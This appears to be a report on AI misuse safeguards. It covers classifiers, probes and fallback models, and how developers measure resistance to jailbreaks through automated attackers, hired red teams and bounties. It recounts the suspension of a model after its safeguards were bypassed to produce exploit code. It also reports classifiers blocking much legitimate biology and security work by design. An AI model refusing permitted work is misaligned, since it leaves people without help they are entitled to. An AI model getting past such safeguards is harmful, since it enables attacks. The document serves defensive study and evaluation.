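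The new system refuses about a third less production traffic than Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design, which refused 0.073% with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. They also compare the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the new system look more than seven times better. The big improvement is in how much computation the system needs, and the last step raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

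These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that covers most of hacking, as Fable's does, will interrupt far more people even if it never misapplies its rules.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for detecting cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models prompted to detect misuse. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put misuse probes into its public Gemini products.

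The main difficulty was long inputs. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole text, which can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a 20,000-token document each score 5, and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.99, so the document looks harmless. The researchers' preferred probe instead averages the scores in each ten-token window and takes the highest average, which here is 5. The drawback is that a longer text has more chances to contain a harmless passage that scores high.

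Training directly on long texts was an alternative, but it raised training costs more than tenfold. The new designs handled long inputs better without that training, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Google's two-stage system allows an exchange if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and consults a language model only in between. Anthropic's system always consults the second classifier before it blocks on a high score. Google's approach saves computation on the obvious cases, but the probe has to be reliable at both ends of its range. When the system sent 8% of cases to the language model, it made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. The study examined only users' prompts, so it doesn't show how well such probes catch a dangerous answer to a mild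 question.

Probes take little compute to run but are hard to reuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) describes a probe that applies one fixed policy and works on only one model, because activations differ between models. Changing the policy means training a new probe. A language model labeled the training data, so the probe can also learn that model's mistakes. The researchers want to build probes that take written instructions, but so far a language model is much easier to adapt to a new policy.

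### Fable's four categories of cyber use

Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards follow Anthropic's two-stage design. To build the training data, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its cyber rules, added variations that resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

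Deciding what to block is the harder problem, because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Anthropic published four categories with examples when Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, after a suspension of more than two weeks.

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
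| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, incident response, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

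Even the prohibited category includes work that defenders do, such as testing whether an intruder could evade antivirus software. Anthropic puts a technique in this category if it helps attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use work is routine for many security professionals, but whether it is legitimate depends on their having permission to attack the system, which a classifier can't verify from the conversation alone.

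Some of the boundaries are also hard to detect from a prompt's text. Malware analysis is benign and looking for flaws in a compiled program is blocked, but both can begin with a request to reverse-engineer an unfamiliar program. Other boundaries depend on what competitors' models can do. If a competitor releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, the same request to find it becomes low-risk by Anthropic's definition.

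Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a slightly misleading one is still likely to be caught. A minor jailbreak might then unlock only something in the margin, such as routine bug-finding, and not the dangerous uses beyond it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users.

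In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so in its view the researchers' method had worked only on requests within the margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

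With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model is better at hacking, but it let everyone look for flaws in source code. The new classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own coverage test. To check how often they blocked harmless work, Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from two older models' cyber-related traffic. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

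### Fallback instead of refusal

Users can accept a wide margin more easily if a blocked request still gets an answer. When Anthropic introduced fallback, it argued that users are far better off with an answer from a good older model than with a refusal. Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, Fable 5's classifiers look for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own.

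When a classifier flags a request, the developer can fall back to a weaker model instead of refusing. False alarms then disrupt users less, so the developer can set a lower threshold for flagging requests. Fallback also limits the harm from requests the classifier catches, because the answer can be only as useful as the weaker model can make it. It doesn't reduce the harm from requests the classifier misses. If users are notified of the switch, attackers can also see that their last attempt failed.

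The weaker model may also behave worse in other ways. Anthropic ran about 720 automated investigations of Fable 5.1 with its classifiers and fallbacks on. Cyber requests went to Opus 4.8, and requests about biology or AI research went to Opus 5. The switches slightly worsened results on several measures of behaviour because a less well aligned model continued the conversation. Anthropic notes that this model is also less able to help with anything dangerous. That makes fallback a reasonable response to a cyberattack, but less obviously so when a false alarm moves a harmless coding task to the weaker model.

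### OpenAI's monitors for biology and cyber requests

OpenAI also runs a check that takes little compute before one that takes more. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner determines which part of the company's list of threats the response falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. The first classifier can be simple because recognising that a question is about viruses is much easier than judging whether the answer is dangerous.

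For Sol and Terra, the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the models' activations. If a classifier flags that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it. The system then resumes or stops the answer. A false alarm at this stage makes the user wait briefly.

OpenAI tested the complete monitoring system on difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic and synthetic ones.

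| Recall | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts a case as caught when either check catches it, the two cyber checks mostly miss the same cases. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only about 5% of cases (0.251 × 0.202), for a recall of 95%. The actual recall is 80.6%, less than one point better than checking answers alone. A second check therefore adds little protection if it misses the same cases as the first.

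OpenAI is less worried about a single harmful answer because a serious attack takes many turns, from dozens to hundreds in cybersecurity. If the monitor had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each harmful request, only about one attacker in 3,600 would get five in a row past it. The chances are no longer independent when a jailbreak works on every request, so OpenAI concentrates on these "universal" jailbreaks.

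OpenAI's recall table doesn't include false positive rates. Recall alone can't show how good a monitor is, because one that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI's figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because each company chose its own examples and set its own boundary for what to block. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI built on the same system and also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

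### Why most alarms can be false

Even when a classifier is very accurate, most of the exchanges it flags can be harmless, because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate. It catches 95 of the harmful exchanges, but it also flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 16% of the roughly 595 flagged exchanges are harmful.

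If h is the share of traffic that is harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is hr/(hr + (1 − h)f). This share depends heavily on h, which nobody knows exactly. The table shows how it changes for the same classifier when only the number of harmful exchanges varies.

| Harmful exchanges per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
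|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |

Raising recall barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, 100 of its 600 alarms would be correct, or 17%. For half the alarms to be correct at 95% recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.0095%, a fifth of its former level.

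An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still be a good reason to block. If helping with one attack is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking one harmless request, blocking makes sense whenever the chance of harm is above about one in 1,000. The 500 people who are wrongly blocked lose an answer, or get one from a weaker model, and can carry on with their work.

A single alarm is a poor reason to ban someone. If every alarm in the example came from a different account and led to a ban, the developer would close about 500 innocent accounts to remove 95 harmful ones. A wrongly banned customer may lose months of work and access to a tool their business depends on, so a ban needs much stronger evidence, such as a pattern across the account's history.

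Simply counting alarms doesn't provide that evidence, because false alarms aren't random. If they were, two on one account would be a rare coincidence. But a penetration tester may trigger the classifier every working day, because each request resembles an attack in the same way. Ten alarms on such an account may be little better evidence of the user's intentions than one.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. This matters when comparing published rates, because a rate per exchange will be much smaller than a rate per session or per user, even for the same classifier.

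### The cost to biologists and security workers

Classifiers burden legitimate users unevenly. Someone who uses Fable to write marketing copy may never trigger one, while a virologist may trigger one with almost every question. An average across all traffic almost completely hides the virologist's problem.

Biology users had the clearest complaint about blocked questions in the summer of 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, including students, doctors, researchers and patients trying to understand lab results.

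In its defence, Anthropic says that useful and dangerous biology often look the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. An attacker can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

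The argument about delay is convincing for people who ask biology questions only occasionally. The broad blocks let them use Fable sooner, and they still got an older model's answers to those questions. The argument is weaker for a full-time virologist, for whom the new model was hardly different from the old one.

The 85% cut in biology blocks in August came from retraining the classifier. Anthropic rewrote its constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and generated new training data from it. Because Anthropic changed the classifier as well as the line between allowed and blocked requests, it may have reduced blocks without missing more harmful requests. Anthropic says the new version still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish recall (the share of such requests caught) before and after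 the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the new version misses more of them.

The update mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Dual-use work remained blocked, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's solution for those professionals is vetted access, because even a more precise classifier would still block their requests, which fall in the category it is meant to block.

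Security workers have a similar complaint, and they may also be short of time, as Hugging Face was when commercial models blocked its analysis of the July attack. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, but evidence from an attack can look just like the attack to a classifier. A weaker fallback model would have been only a partial solution in such an emergency.

OpenAI made its cyber safeguards stricter that same month. It says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they can obstruct harmless users. These users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Both companies say they would rather start strict and relax the rules as their classifiers improve.

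Anthropic's changes since June have partly followed that plan, though July's new classifier went against it. Anthropic uses "false positives" in two ways, so its announcements of fewer false positives need careful reading. In its June and July posts, the term includes harmless requests that it blocks on purpose as part of the safety margin. The definition in the Fable 5.1 card excludes these, so a developer who adopts it can reduce false positives just by deciding to block more harmless requests on purpose. A count of blocked legitimate work, broken down by profession, would be harder to improve that way and more useful to the people affected.

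## Measuring how well safeguards resist determined users

A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests may give little protection against someone who keeps changing a request until one version gets through. Developers therefore test their safeguards in several ways, from replaying known attacks to paying outsiders to invent new ones. The more realistic tests cost more, and their results are harder to interpret because they often show only how many hours people spent trying without success.

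### Known attacks and ordinary traffic

The test that takes the least effort measures what share of a stored collection of harmful examples the safeguards catch. A developer can repeat it after every change to check that old attacks still fail. OpenAI ran this check on Astra and found no material regressions. But a collection can become too easy. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially everything in Anthropic's collection, so Anthropic can't use it to tell whether the next version is better.

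The score also depends on where the test prompts came from. OpenAI's fixed set consists of prompts that automated attackers wrote to get past its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and 59.0% of the cyber prompts, while Astra refused 97.3% and 91.5%. Some of that gain comes from using prompts that target the older models' weaknesses. OpenAI explains this in Astra's system card, but its *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, gives the cyber figures without the explanation. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned one attacker's style. The production classifiers were off, so the scores measure the model alone.

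Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks in this set, which is good evidence that it detects attacks by unfamiliar people. But the exchanges were fixed, so the attackers could not see what the probe blocked and try something else.

Developers use real traffic to measure how often a safeguard wrongly blocks honest users. Ordinary traffic contains few skilled attacks, so it reveals almost nothing about how well the safeguard resists them. The two should still be measured together, because a safeguard that refuses more harmful requests can also refuse more harmless ones. In SecureBio's test of Astra's biology safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also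 refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%.

The labels can be wrong too. Anthropic used a language model as a grader to decide which vulnerability-finding requests in its traffic were defensive. By the grader's labels, Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive requests than Fable 5 and slightly fewer than Opus 5, although the difference from Opus 5 is probably noise. If the grader mistook a defensive request for an attack, blocking it would not count as a wrongful block.

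### Automated attackers that adapt

An automated attacker can learn from each refusal and keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all n attempts is 0.99^n, which is 90% for 10 attempts, 37% for 100 and under 2% for 400. A patient attacker can therefore be almost certain to get through even when the safeguard stops nearly every attempt.

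OpenAI allows for this by reporting results for different numbers of attempts. Its attackers converse with the model and adjust their approach, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that were quite different from those used in its training. This test also ran without the production classifiers.

Fable 5.1 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker, which targets the model and its safeguards together, about as well as Fable 5 did. Anthropic had removed two tasks from the test, added seven and upgraded the model that checks for cheating, so it reran the older models instead of reusing their published scores. Changes like these can make scores from different system cards misleading to compare.

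Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI security, ran its automated attacker, Shade, against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. Shade got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Even with no successes in 100, the true success rate on similar harmful questions could still be about 3%. In another 24 scenarios, each based on a file with a known vulnerability, Shade obtained no working exploit. It did get Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic permits.

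Developers also publish how much computing they use for such attacks. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It reports about 200,000 for Astra, but that figure covers only one measured portion of the work and only the computing used by the model under attack, so the two totals don't show that OpenAI tested Astra less. Neither total measures resistance, because a better attacker finds more jailbreaks with the same computing.

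OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits from Astra, and the company added protections against them. Its attackers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. But outsiders also have automated methods, such as a technique the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a developer's own attacker finds no jailbreaks, that may be because it is weaker than the ones outsiders use.

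### Hired testers

People can notice opportunities that an automated attacker was not designed to look for. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. Its testers tried to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities in a sandbox, so success was clearly defined as a working exploit.

The testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one contained only permitted work. Six of the others produced no working exploit. The remaining four produced working exploits, each with a weaker model's help.

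Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable. If so, the four exploits show almost no gain from using Fable. Giving the same testers a weaker model alone, for the same time and on the same tasks, would test this, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

Another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. This is consistent with the other results, but the number of prompts is a poor measure of the effort that went into them. A thousand variations on one idea may test a safeguard less thoroughly than ten prompts from someone who has spent a week studying the safeguard.

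OpenAI hired four private teams to attack Astra's safeguards and gave them grey-box access, which let them see some of the system's inner workings, including which stage had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI's own search had found some that helped with exploits. To meet the criteria, a jailbreak must unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task, so the teams' result doesn't rule out jailbreaks that fall short of that standard.

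### Why the unguarded model is the yardstick

A tester can run an exploit to see whether it works, but can't safely test instructions for a chemical weapon by following them. Counting every non-refusal as a break of the safeguards would be misleading, because a jailbroken model may give a vague or wrong answer.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much ability a model loses when jailbroken, using multiple-choice questions from the GPQA science test. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 32.3% under one kind of jailbreak and 49% under another. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the first jailbreak removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. Both got past a safeguard, but an attacker would have learned far less from the first.

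Their attack tests therefore compare each answer with one from the same model without safeguards. Language models turn the unguarded answers into a list of the details a useful answer should contain, then check the jailbroken answer against it. If the unguarded answer contains 12 of the details and the jailbroken answer contains 6, the jailbreak has recovered half of the available help. The comparison also distinguishes a strong safeguard from a lack of knowledge in the model.

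The comparison covers a set of questions because building a weapon takes many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a beginner needs detailed, correct help with most of those steps and lacks the expertise to check the answers. A universal jailbreak is worrying because it gives a beginner roughly as much help as a model without safeguards would.

The usual pass mark of half the unguarded detail is a convention. A shorter answer may leave out the one step a beginner would get wrong, or it may leave out only background. The pass mark also becomes more demanding as models improve, because half of a very capable model's answer could be more useful than all of an older model's. A safeguard with the same score on two generations of models may therefore allow more dangerous help on the newer one.

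### Open bounties

A bounty programme pays people who find weaknesses, so it can draw on more attackers than a developer could hire. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype of its first constitutional classifiers. To win a prize of up to $15,000, they had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

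Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. When the graders required about the same detail as the unguarded model, nobody got more than six. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the software around the classifiers. An attacker could exploit either kind of flaw, so the tests have to cover the whole running system.

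Anthropic says participants spent over 3,000 hours on the testing. Its average estimate, based on usage logs and participants' own reports, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic tested the first practical version of the safeguards with automated attacks, so the result from human testers doesn't apply directly to that version.

For later systems, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and raised the top prize to between $25,000 and $35,000. They counted an attack as a serious break if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

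| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two language models in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe, then language model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Its one serious break took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four. They may well be right, but one break is very little evidence. If the final system were as weak as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious breaks on average, and they would produce one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

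For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, and paid more for universal jailbreaks. This should have helped the attackers, which makes the low rates more impressive. But the changes also make it harder to tell how much of the difference came from the classifiers.

The zero for the two language models in sequence covers only the bounty programme, where 569,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak. Expert attackers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

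### What a null result rules out

If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so after T hours without a success, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is about 3/T. For 1,700 hours, that is one universal jailbreak in about 570 hours.

| Test | Hours without a universal jailbreak | Highest compatible rate |
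|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1 | 74 | One in 25 hours |
| Bounty on the final system | 1,700 | One in 570 hours |
| Bounty on the first prototype | 3,000 | One in 1,000 hours |

These are upper limits, and the true rates could be much lower. The table can't be used to rank the safeguards, because the tests covered different subjects and defined success differently. The Trajectory Labs test was also too short, at 74 hours, to rule out much. Even if testers found a universal jailbreak every 25 hours on average, they would have a 5% chance of finding none in that time.

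The formula assumes that the hours are independent, so that one person's hundredth hour is as likely to produce a break as another person's first. That is doubtful because attackers learn as they go. The 1,700 hours could have come from 57 people working about 30 hours each, or from 170 people who gave up after ten. In the second case, nobody would have worked long enough to find a break that takes one person 30 hours.

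The one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. If an attack on the final system needs that much sustained work, 1,700 hours amount to at most 17 full attempts. At the same confidence level, 17 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 16% per attempt. The same test could be reported as 17 people failing, which would impress readers much less than 1,700 hours.

The formula also assumes that all attackers are equally able. Suppose one person in 100 can break a safeguard in 30 hours and the other 99 never could. If a programme had 57 randomly chosen people each work for 30 hours, there would be a 56% chance that none of them could break it. The programme would then report a clean result for a safeguard that some people can break in less than a week. The success of experts outside the bounty programme suggests that differences in skill and tools matter in practice.

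Money can also distort the result. A prize of $35,000 may not attract the best attackers, and someone who could profit more from a jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret. A developer could make null results more informative by publishing how many people took part, how long each worked and how many had broken similar systems before, rather than only the total hours.

### How long experts need

A bounty might miss skilled attackers such as AISI's testers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was taking more effort. Experts took 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in the newer of two models released six months apart.

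*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies, who works at AISI, also found wide differences between subjects. An attack might take five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, so a developer can't assume from its biology result that its other safeguards are as strong. Differences in models' capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering effort.

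The figures for 2026 concern cybersecurity. In the spring, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in OpenAI's test set, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final fix. In July, AISI was still finding universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching had evidently missed some jailbreaks.

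These hours aren't comparable with hours spent on a bounty. For earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so the testers could attack others separately. AISI's GPT-5.6 testers also had extensive grey-box access. An outsider with the same skill would probably need longer.

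The time needed to find a jailbreak also differs from the time needed to use it. Once someone publishes a working method, the next attacker may need only minutes to get through, until the developer blocks that method. AISI's figures therefore measure how hard it is for the first attacker to get through.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with the less restricted Mythos 5 for a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days that month because Amazon reported a way to make it find software flaws and, in one case, write exploit code.

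| Date in June–July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 12 June | After learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposes export controls on both models. Anthropic suspends them for everyone. |
| 12–30 June | Anthropic reviews the evidence with the government and Amazon, tests weaker models and trains a new classifier. |
| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. |
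| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide. |

The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals even inside the United States, so the government apparently thought the bypass serious enough to justify urgent restrictions. However, the public account of its reasoning comes mostly from Anthropic, which says officials acted after learning of the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, the government's own testers didn't regard the bypass as proof that the original safeguards were weak. But the government issued the order before that testing was finished, and it could reasonably have wanted to stop access first after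 a report of a bypass in a three-day-old model.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor and limited to the safety margin because weaker models matched its results in a retest. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

Security practice gives some support to this view. Anthropic points out that security experts have long believed that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and that the US government agrees. By that standard, getting a model to find ordinary bugs does little harm. The argument is weaker for the exploit code, because Anthropic itself blocks automatic exploit generation. Anthropic's best defence there is that many weaker models could write the same code.

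The retest shows that this particular output gave attackers nothing new, but Anthropic's account describes no test of whether the method would also work on a vulnerability that only Fable 5 could find. Such a test would have shown whether the bypass was limited to the safety margin or had only been tried on easy targets. Anthropic blocked the method anyway, which was sensible given that uncertainty.

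The bypass was a real failure, because the classifiers let through something they were meant to block. But it was also close to harmless, because it added little to what attackers could already do. The companies and the government had no agreed way to combine these judgements, and Anthropic proposed one soon afterwards.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four qualities and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

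| Quality | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches experts' work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

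Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could greatly help an expert hacker but require an expert prompter to use it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to find it is.

Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow method exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with another.

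Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model discovers it that month, when no other tool can find it. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is severe. In a third case, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

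The example explains why Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor. If weaker models really could do everything that Fable 5 did, the bypass that led to a 19-day suspension added no capability and would be rated CJS-0. That rating would have given the government a reason not to restrict the model, provided it trusted the retest.

The level can fall over time without any improvement in the safeguards, because each new public model raises the baseline. Scoring against that baseline is a reasonable way to judge what one jailbreak adds to an attacker's options, but a poor way to judge whether a developer's safeguards are getting better, since a safeguard could fail just as often every year while its failures received lower scores.

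In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic says that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Critical is the top level of the scale, so this statement does not rule out a jailbreak rated High. A method that a hired tester finds and keeps confidential also scores zero for discoverability, which makes a critical rating less likely for the jailbreaks that a developer learns about first. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in its test, which is a separate and more informative result.

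### Who should assign the score

The obvious objection to the scale is that Anthropic designed it after a costly dispute over its own model, and the scale would have supported Anthropic's side. Anthropic would also often apply the scale itself. A developer that scores its own failures chooses which weaker models to compare, how hard to try with them and whether a jailbreak counts as broad. The rule against lowering a level doesn't help much if the original scores are too lenient.

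Anthropic has reduced the problem in some ways. It published the scale as a draft, asked for criticism and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Quartz reported that Anthropic also planned a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 and earlier government access to future models. Outsiders can therefore challenge both the rules and the company's claims about its safeguards. OpenAI says it is also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

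But most of these partners build or sell AI models, and they share an interest in avoiding another sudden suspension. Adding more companies could make the scale more consistent without making it more independent.

The objection is much stronger against self-scoring than against the four qualities. Regardless of who wrote the list, a government deciding whether to restrict a model would need to know how much a jailbreak adds to what users can do, how widely it works and how easily others could use it. Software developers also know their systems best and will usually have to make the first assessment, because a serious jailbreak needs a response before a committee could review it.

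CAISI or AISI could then check any score that a developer uses to argue for keeping a model on the market. For this, the developer would have to share its method in confidence, name its baseline models and give the score for each quality as well as the total. In the Amazon case, an outside assessor could also have tried the bypass on harder vulnerabilities to test the score of zero for capability gain, on which the whole rating depends.

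## Abuse monitoring, account bans and vetted access

Some attacks get past both the model's training and the classifiers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It wanted any remaining ones to be slow and costly enough that it could detect them before attackers used them at scale, which depends on abuse monitoring.

### What companies store

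A company can only compare conversations that it has kept. When businesses use OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and monitors that traffic itself. It stores prompts and answers for human review in the customer's region, with a separate store for each customer resource. Its documentation gives no retention period, but Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Microsoft keeps the data for up to 30 days.

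Anthropic has a stricter rule for its strongest models. In June 2026, it withdrew the option of zero data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under this option, which many businesses had used with earlier models, the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule now covers all six Fable and Mythos models from 5 to 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

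| | OpenAI's API | Microsoft's Azure | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by default | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Prompts and answers for human review | All prompts and answers |
| Usual period | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days |
| Who can avoid storage | Approved customers | Approved customers | Eligible customers, for a limited time and on Fable only |

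### From a flag to a ban

Abuse monitoring starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.

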